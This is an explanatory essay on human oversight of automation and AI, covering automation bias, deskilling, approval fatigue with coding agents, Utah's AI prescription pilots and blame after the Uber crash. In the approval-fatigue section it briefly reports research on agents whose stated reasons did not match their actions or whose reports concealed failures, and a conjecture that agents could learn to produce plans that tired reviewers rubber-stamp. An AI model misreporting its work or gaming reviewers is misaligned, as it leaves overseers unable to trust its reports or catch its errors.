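Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared radiologists' accuracy when suggestions were right with their accuracy when suggestions were wrong, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping with hard cases. The researchers made up the AI and chose how often it would be wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts are swayed by advice they believe comes from an AI, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many cancers its own radiologists would miss.

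### Anchoring and the heart-sound trial

People may accept a wrong suggestion partly because they see it before they have formed a view. Psychologists call this anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, though the number had nothing to do with the question.

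If anchoring is the problem, reviewers should do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 48 participants. The participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors.

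Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them it had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had set its answers by hand so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the second ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

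Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening to the recording. The others listened first, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block. They did better than it in the later blocks, so they were catching some of its errors, but they did worse than the second group had done before seeing the AI's answers.

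Answering first did not help. In the last block, the final answers of participants who did so were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that answering first is harmful. But it does show that anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who changed their answer to match the AI's replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

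After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers as the AI deteriorated, even though those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement rather than the AI, perhaps because of its advertised accuracy.

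Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so fatigue could explain some of the decline. It probably does not explain most of it, because the answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not get significantly worse. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI's wrong answers in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures. Real doctors would know much more about a patient, but they would also be busier.

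### Losing track of the situation

A reviewer who takes over from a machine needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which includes perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. A driver who has been watching a film while the car steers may look up and see a lorry, a cyclist and a junction, but need several seconds to work out that the lorry is about to turn across the cyclist's path.

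In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants choose routes in a navigation task, some by themselves and others with differing amounts of help from an expert system that later failed. After the failure, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than people who had been choosing routes by themselves. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

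This kind of loss can happen within a single session, without any decline in skill. The caseworker may still know how to compare payslips with declared wages, but if the software has handled a claim for six months, she won't know that the claimant changed jobs in March.

### Deskilling

Deskilling takes longer, because people lose the ability to do the task itself. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

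The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the result. One important change was that Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the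 new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

Another figure in the study makes the cause harder to identify. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with the AI. That was more than they found without it in the same period, but less than they had found before it was introduced. The drop from the earlier period could be due to chance. But if the AI helps detection, as trials suggest, a lower rate even with the AI may mean that the patients or working conditions had changed too.

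Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They had been practising medicine for an average of 27.6 years, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory confirmation. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after it was removed.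 Less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI, but their rate after it was removed was not significantly different from their rate before they had it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harmful effect might therefore be temporary. The Norwegian result also does not rule out deskilling, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a decline of about 5 percentage points. The evidence that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy is suggestive but unsettled. Neither study followed people who had never learned to do it without AI, the group that worried Bainbridge most.

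### Approval fatigue with AI agents

Many AI agents ask users for permission before actions such as editing a file or running a command. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

Suppose the caseworker has an agent tidy up 300 claim files, and it asks for permission 80 times. All but one of the requests are to open a file or correct a postcode, and the other is to overwrite the field that records paydays. By the time she reaches that one, she has learned that requests are nearly always harmless and that refusing one delays work she wants done. Harmful requests are rare, as in the luggage experiment, and here there is also a small penalty for being careful.

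Reading each request may not be enough either, because actions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. The agent might ask to copy some files into a shared folder and, 20 minutes later, ask to give an outside contractor access to that folder. Both requests look reasonable, but together they would give the contractor claimants' private records. She would notice only if she remembered the first request when she saw the second.

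A reviewer could check the agent's full record of its actions, but it may be far too long. If ten minutes of the agent's work produces a 40,000-word record, reading it at 250 words a minute would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The reviewer is more likely to read the agent's own summary, but that needs checking too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

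The speed of agents makes all this worse, because a user who checks every step loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Understandably, some users skim or switch to automatic approval.

These are good reasons to expect approval fatigue, but there is less direct evidence of how often it leads users to approve something harmful. In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues cite some self-reports, such as a complaint that approving a coding agent's work is "stultifying". They also cite research on experienced software developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This evidence shows that people feel bored and take shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests they approve.

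The closest measurements come from older software. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received automatic reminders about patients' care. With each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. A tired clinician ignores a reminder, whereas a tired user of an agent approves its request, but both responses let work continue.

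Mitchell and colleagues also propose a feedback loop in which users' fatigue could affect the agents' behavior. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents might learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate that this has happened.

### Good advice rejected, and good reasons to rely on a machine

People do not always defer to machines. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game that tested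 whether they repaid a loan. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

Some professionals chose without help. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

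The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. When an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

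But the recommendations still affected whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against both women and Italians. A weak influence on each choice was enough to change the overall pattern. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The researchers had told them about the bias, so their difficulty was different from that of the doctors who failed to notice a malfunction.

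Reliance on a machine can also be rational. Suppose the caseworker reviews 1,000 flags, 20 of which are wrong, and spends four minutes on each. If she catches half the wrong flags, she works about 67 hours to correct ten errors, or nearly seven hours per error. That effort may be well worth it to a claimant who would otherwise lose her home. But a caseworker whose manager counts only how many files she completes has little reason to make it, even if she understands the risk.

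The participants in the heart-sound trial also had a reason to defer. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly alone, believes the AI is 96% accurate, and has no reason to think she and the AI make mistakes on the same recordings. When they disagree, either the AI is right and she is wrong (0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of all recordings) or she is right and the AI is wrong (0.04 × 0.75 = 3%). The AI would therefore be right in eight out of nine disagreements, and she would be sensible to change her answer.

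On the same figures, though, she should expect to disagree with the AI on only 27% of recordings, or roughly three in a block of ten. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, she would disagree with it on seven or eight. Deferring to the AI was reasonable at first, but that many disagreements were strong evidence that it was no longer 96% accurate. The participants who answered first were in the best position to notice this, since they had their own answers to compare with the AI's. Yet only eight of those 24 said they had noticed a decline, even when the researchers asked.

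## Does partial automation lead to full automation?

Many people expect partial automation to be temporary. They think software that now recommends decisions will soon make them, and that eventually nobody will check it. This prediction combines two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that organisations eventually remove the person formally. For example, the benefit agency stops sending flags to the caseworker and lets the software suspend payments. Anyone could confirm this by reading the agency's procedures.

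The other claim is that the person stays in the process but stops making the decisions, so it is automated in practice. The procedures would look the same as before, so to notice the change, an observer would need to know how the caseworker responds when a flag is wrong.

An agency's decision to keep or remove a human reviewer need not depend on whether the reviewer catches errors. To save a salary, it might dismiss a caseworker who still catches them, or it might employ one for decades who catches none.

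### Systems that advise and systems that act

*Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (Friedman and Kahn, 1992) examines what happens to responsibility when people delegate decisions to computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it distinguishes two designs. An open-loop system recommends an action, and a person chooses whether to follow it. A closed-loop system makes the decision and acts on it without human oversight. The terms can be confusing because the open-loop system is the one with a person in the loop. The computer cannot complete the loop until that person acts.

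Friedman and Kahn argued that computers cannot be morally responsible, because they lack intentionality. But people can easily come to feel that a computer has taken over responsibility. They thought this illusion was especially strong with closed-loop systems and with systems that are established as experts in their field. They recommended building open-loop systems and involving users in the design.

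However, an open-loop system can also gain a reputation as an expert. After three years of good recommendations, the caseworker may feel that the software has already made the decision by the time a file reaches her. An open-loop design therefore keeps her formally in charge but doesn't ensure that she exercises judgement. It is also easy to convert to full automation, because the software already gathers the data, analyses it and recommends a suspension. A developer may only need to connect the recommendation to the payment system.

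### Why people hand over more decisions

When software has a good record, human review looks unnecessary. If caseworkers confirmed 990 of the 1,000 cases the software flagged last year, their manager might conclude that review changes almost nothing. But their agreement is evidence that the software is accurate only if they checked the files. Caseworkers who never opened a file would have confirmed all 1,000 flags, so careless review can strengthen the apparent case for abolishing review.

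Review also takes as long when the machine is right as when it is wrong. A caseworker who spends four minutes on each flagged file and catches half the errors needs 80 minutes per correction when 10% of the flags are wrong, but more than 13 hours when 1% are. A manager may therefore find review harder to justify as the software improves.

Staff shortages add to this pressure. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at the hospital group Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to be gone by 2035. He describes AI as an important tool for coping with the change.

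Competition can push organisations to remove reviewers they would rather keep. If one bank approves loans in two minutes and another takes a day because its staff check each application, borrowers may choose the faster bank. Moor warned that economic pressure could discourage people from asking whether a computer was competent. Military planners cite the speed of war as a similar pressure. The benefit agency does not compete for claimants, but budget cuts could also push it to remove reviewers.

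Reviewers also have personal reasons to agree with the machine. Confirming a flag takes one click, but if the caseworker overrides it, she may have to explain why in writing, and she may be blamed if the claim later proves fraudulent. Some employers set targets for agreement, as a US insurer's subsidiary reportedly did for staff using nH Predict, which estimates how long patients need care.

Employers can reduce this imbalance by asking reviewers for reasons whatever they decide. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants in a flight simulation had to justify their strategies and results. This made them less likely to miss events that the automation failed to report or to follow its wrong instructions. They also performed better overall. A caseworker who handles 120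 files a day couldn't write a justification for each one, but she could explain a few chosen at random.

Deskilling makes automation harder to reverse. If the agency dismisses its caseworkers and the software then proves unreliable, the agency must recruit and train new ones while claims keep arriving. It may keep the software even if it would not choose to install it again.

Where the law forbids solely automated decisions, the agency facing these pressures cannot openly remove the caseworker, but it can give her so many files that she stops checking them.

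### How people supervise a coding agent

Coding agents provide unusually detailed evidence because their developers can record what users approve and when they intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have every action approved automatically.

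Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step (human in the loop), whereas many experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something needs correcting (human on the loop).

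The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful supervision than they appear. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. If a beginner's turn contained ten actions and an expert's 20, then at the rates Anthropic found, the beginner would interrupt about once in 200 actions and the expert about once in 222.

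The comparison also doesn't show how much individual users changed, because people who kept using the product for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

Anthropic's staff intervened in an agent's work an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have intervened less because it needed less correction. Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step of a long task is impractical.

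In August 2026 Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval as the default in Claude Code on several of its plans. Under the new default, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a separate automated check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic justified the change partly by noting that users approved 97% of the agent's requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless. But the company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

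The testers became less careful as they approved more requests. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the self-reports Mitchell and colleagues cited.

The testers would have added little to the automated check, since they refused only six commands that it allowed. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the check objected would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the check alone.

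Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the test. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have paid more attention if their own files had been at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people or the automated check would wrongly block safe ones.

If the test reflects how people normally use the agent, approval was already automatic in practice for many of them. Anthropic used this as a reason to formally remove the approval step. That is a good argument if the automated check protects users better, but a developer could also respond to approval fatigue by asking only about riskier actions.

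People also still make some decisions. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, though they may often have disliked the approach rather than spotted a danger. The agent also resumes asking for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. This figure, which Anthropic produced itself, shows rapid delegation, but people still supervise the work.

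### Utah plans to remove doctors in stages

In Utah, the company Doctronic and state officials planned from the start to reduce human review. A pilot that began in December 2025 lets Doctronic's software handle requests to renew prescriptions. The software checks the patient's identity and earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and recommends whether to renew. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software may not start new treatments or handle controlled substances.

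State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

When the pilot became public, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". This described the plan more accurately than how the pilot was operating. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

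According to HLTH (2026), clinicians were to review the first 250 renewals, then a 10% sample, and eventually do only random audits. Medical Economics (2026) instead reports that physicians must review 250 decisions in each class of drug, and the article on Utah's experiment gives the figure as 250 patients.

The difference affects how likely the reviews are to include a rare, dangerous error. Suppose the software would recommend a seriously dangerous renewal once in every 1,000 cases. The chance that 250 reviews included no such case would be 78%. If doctors reviewed 250 cases for each of ten drug classes, or 2,500 in total, that chance would fall to about 8%.

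Doctors still had a role in the early results. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases, the software requested more information or a closer check, which doctors considered too cautious in 31% of these cases.

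Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. Without review, those 65 prescriptions would go to a pharmacy. Doctronic earlier claimed that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News (2026)), but that is a different measure, and the 91% is more relevant to renewals.

Some of the 65 might harm no one, because a doctor may only want a blood test first. By the time of its update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most. However, if the doctors saw the software's recommendation before forming their own view, automation bias may have made them agree more often than they otherwise would have.

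The organisers of the Doctronic pilot intend to remove doctors from routine decisions. In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But in October, about ten months after the pilot began, doctors still had to approve every recommendation, as Origo reports.

A newer Utah pilot goes further. Since October 2026 an app from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe eight acne creams and gels to people who may never have used them before. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages of review:

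| Stage | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 patients | Prescriptions already sent, once a week |
| After that | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

The person is in the loop only for the first 100 patients. Later reviews come after the prescriptions have gone out. They may reveal a pattern of errors, but they can also miss one. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of including none of the ten.

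The acne creams are fairly low-risk, so this is easier to accept than it would be for heart drugs. The danger is that officials might treat success with the creams as evidence about medicines where errors are harder to notice and more harmful.

Doctors have influenced the pilots without stopping them. Utah's medical licensing board objected that the state had not consulted it about Doctronic, and warned that the pilot put residents at risk. The state continued the pilot but dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met with the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

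The state also approved an AI prescription refill service from August AI. Prescribers will at first review refills before they reach patients, and later only afterwards (Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026)). HealthDay reports that the company needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. This requirement will protect patients only if regulators sometimes refuse approval.

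### Fields that took other paths

Routine decisions about student loans, speeding tickets and tax returns have moved almost all the way to full automation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, but a speed camera applies the same rule to everyone. Managers and computer experts still exercise judgement, but in advance, when they turn the law into software.

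Automation has reduced theUI crew needed to fly large airliners but has not replaced the pilots. Many large airliners of the 1950s carried a flight engineer, and some also had a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1980s, automation and better instruments allowed new airliners to fly without them. Large passenger airliners still carry two pilots, even though the autopilot flies most of a typical journey. A second pilot can take over if the first falls ill, and each can check the other's work. Regulators' crew requirements also prevent airlines from competing by removing the second pilot to save a salary.

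Airliners still have two pilots, which is strong evidence that automation doesn't inevitably lead to the formal removal of human operators. It is weaker evidence that automation hasn't taken over in practice, because the pilots may not both be paying attention or still be able to fly well by hand.

Some driverless-car companies tried to avoid shared driving. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, let employees try a system that drove on motorways while they supervised it. Some stopped paying attention, so the company decided to develop cars that would not rely on the passenger to take over. Its customers therefore never went through a stage of partial automation, but the reason for the decision supports the worry that partial automation leads to full automation in practice. The company also used trained safety drivers during testing and later removed them from some cars,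 much as Utah plans to do with doctors.

Developers can also reduce a system's autonomy after granting it, at least when they control the system and notice the harm. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused a long-running agent after incidents and then restricted it. A benefit agency that had already dismissed its caseworkers would find this harder.

Organisations that use the same technology don't all seem to be following the same path. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, banking and aviation. Two of the researchers had previously described organisations as moving through five levels towards autonomous software engineering. After the interviews, the team replaced those levels with eight separate dimensions, such as how much authority an agent has and how people oversee it.

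They argue that a higher level isn't inherently better, and that an organisation should match an agent's authority to its own ability to check the agent's work. The interviews took place in March and April 2026, so they show how organisations differed then, but not whether those differences will shrink over ten years.

### A law, an incentive or a choice?

Partial automation doesn't inevitably lead to full automation. Forty years of two-pilot airliners are good evidence that people can choose to stop partway. People who work with an automated system don't inevitably defer to it, either. In the European Commission's experiment, hiring and lending professionals often rejected their AI's advice.

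The evidence better fits a common incentive to save time, which nearly every organisation that pays for review shares. Reviewers who handle many similar requests in a row also tend to stop looking closely. The case is strongest for frequent, low-stakes approvals, such as those Anthropic studied, and weaker where errors are visible and serious or where regulators require people to stay involved.

People still choose how to respond to the incentive. Utah's officials signed an agreement to reduce review, and Anthropic changed a default setting. Both may have had good reasons, but calling the result inevitable would suggest that they didn't need to justify their decisions.

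Individual cases can't show how often partial automation leads to full automation, because people are more likely to write about a system that has just lost its reviewers than about one that has kept them for 20 years. Researchers could get better evidence by choosing several hundred partly automated systems when they are introduced, following all of them for a decade, and counting how many lost their reviewers, kept them or added more.

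They would also need to measure whether the remaining reviewers were deciding anything, which override rates alone cannot show. Suppose caseworkers override 5% of flags in one year and 1% a few years later, and every override is correct. The software's error rate may have fallen from 10% to 2% while caseworkers still catch half the errors, in which case 1% of flags now lead to a wrongful suspension. Or the error rate may still be 10% and caseworkers now catch only a tenth of the errors, in which case 9% of flags do. Testing caseworkers with flags known to be wrong would help distinguish these cases.

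An agency with many offices could then test the causes by experiment. It might randomly assign some offices to have caseworkers justify a sample of their confirmations as well as their overrides, and others to give them eight minutes per file instead of four. If caseworkers in those offices kept catching errors while those elsewhere stopped, the agency would know that its working conditions, and not automation alone, had turned review into a formality.

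## How can a human reviewer end up carrying the designers' responsibility?

Even when working conditions turn review into a formality, the reviewer's name goes on each decision. If the cleaner complains about her lost payment, her file will show that a caseworker confirmed the flag, but probably not who chose to collect monthly totals or who allowed four minutes per file.

### Choices made before the reviewer sees a case

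By the time a flag reaches the caseworker, developers and managers have settled most of what she can do about it.

| Choice | At the benefit agency | Effect on the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The software looks for mismatched wages | An honest mismatch reaches her as suspected fraud |
| Data | It collects calendar-month totals | A second payday looks like hidden income |
| Error threshold | It flags scores above 80 | The cleaner, at 87, is among her cases |
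| Default | Nothing happens until she confirms | Each suspension looks like her own decision |
| Time allowed | She must clear 120 files a day | She can't phone many employers |
| Information shown | Her screen shows two totals and a score | She can't see the paydays |

Suppose ten of the day's 120 flags are wrong. The reviewer catches two, but would catch eight if her screen showed the paydays. Six of the day's eight wrongful suspensions are then due to the screen's design, though her name is on all eight.

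Safety investigators sometimes use a substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise. They ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. In those six suspensions, another competent caseworker probably would have, so disciplining or replacing the caseworker would not prevent similar mistakes.

### Who gets the blame

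The best-known term for this misplaced blame, "moral crumple zone," comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the machine's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and an indirect one misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

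Rules can shift responsibility onto the human even when no one is looking for a scapegoat. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine, by contrast, largely escaped blame. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians also could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients' reports of pain. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly after accidents that make the news immediately.

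Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is. But there is some experimental support. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that people blamed the driver more than the car when they read about hypothetical crashes in which both had made mistakes and the car was automated.

### Who feels responsible

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, described a different problem, which she called a moral buffer. This is a feature of a system, such as its interface, that distances users from the consequences of their actions. Her example is APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors to use it only for consultation, but a doctor who relies on it may come to feel that the computer decided to end life support.

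Elish's term concerns whom other people blame, and Cummings's concerns how responsible the user feels. Both can apply to the same case. The caseworker may feel that the software suspended the cleaner's payments, while her manager records the suspension as the caseworker's mistake. A conscientious caseworker may instead feel responsible for a suspension that everyone else blames on the software.

Much of the evidence for moral buffers is indirect. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 35% refused when the other person was out of sight and 70% when that person was visible. But in the version with 70% refusal, participants also had to hold the person's hand on a shock plate, so visibility was not the only difference. Neither version involved a computer. She also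 cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. The interviews don't show whether the students would take less care themselves.

Designers may have a moral buffer too. The developer who chose monthly totals never meets the cleaner and can assume a caseworker will catch any mistakes. If the caseworker assumes the developer tested the software on people with unusual paydays, each is relying on a check the other hasn't made.

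### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was "on the loop", meaning that she was supposed to watch the road while the car drove and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

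| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away, at 39 mph |

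Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber also meant the pause to give the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. When the alarm sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. By then the braking that Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard only to lessen the impact.

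Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test also found that an ordinary Volvo of that model would avoid a dummy pedestrian or slow down significantly.

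Each car once carried a second employee, but Uber cut that position in the autumn of 2017, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining driver, but managers seldom checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

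Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time.

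The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and inadequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the law journal post *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

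Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report and expected the crash to fit her pattern. Within days, the Tempe police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. But Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could see the road, knew the rule about phones, and could have put hers away, as many people in her position would have done. She deserves blame for not doing so.

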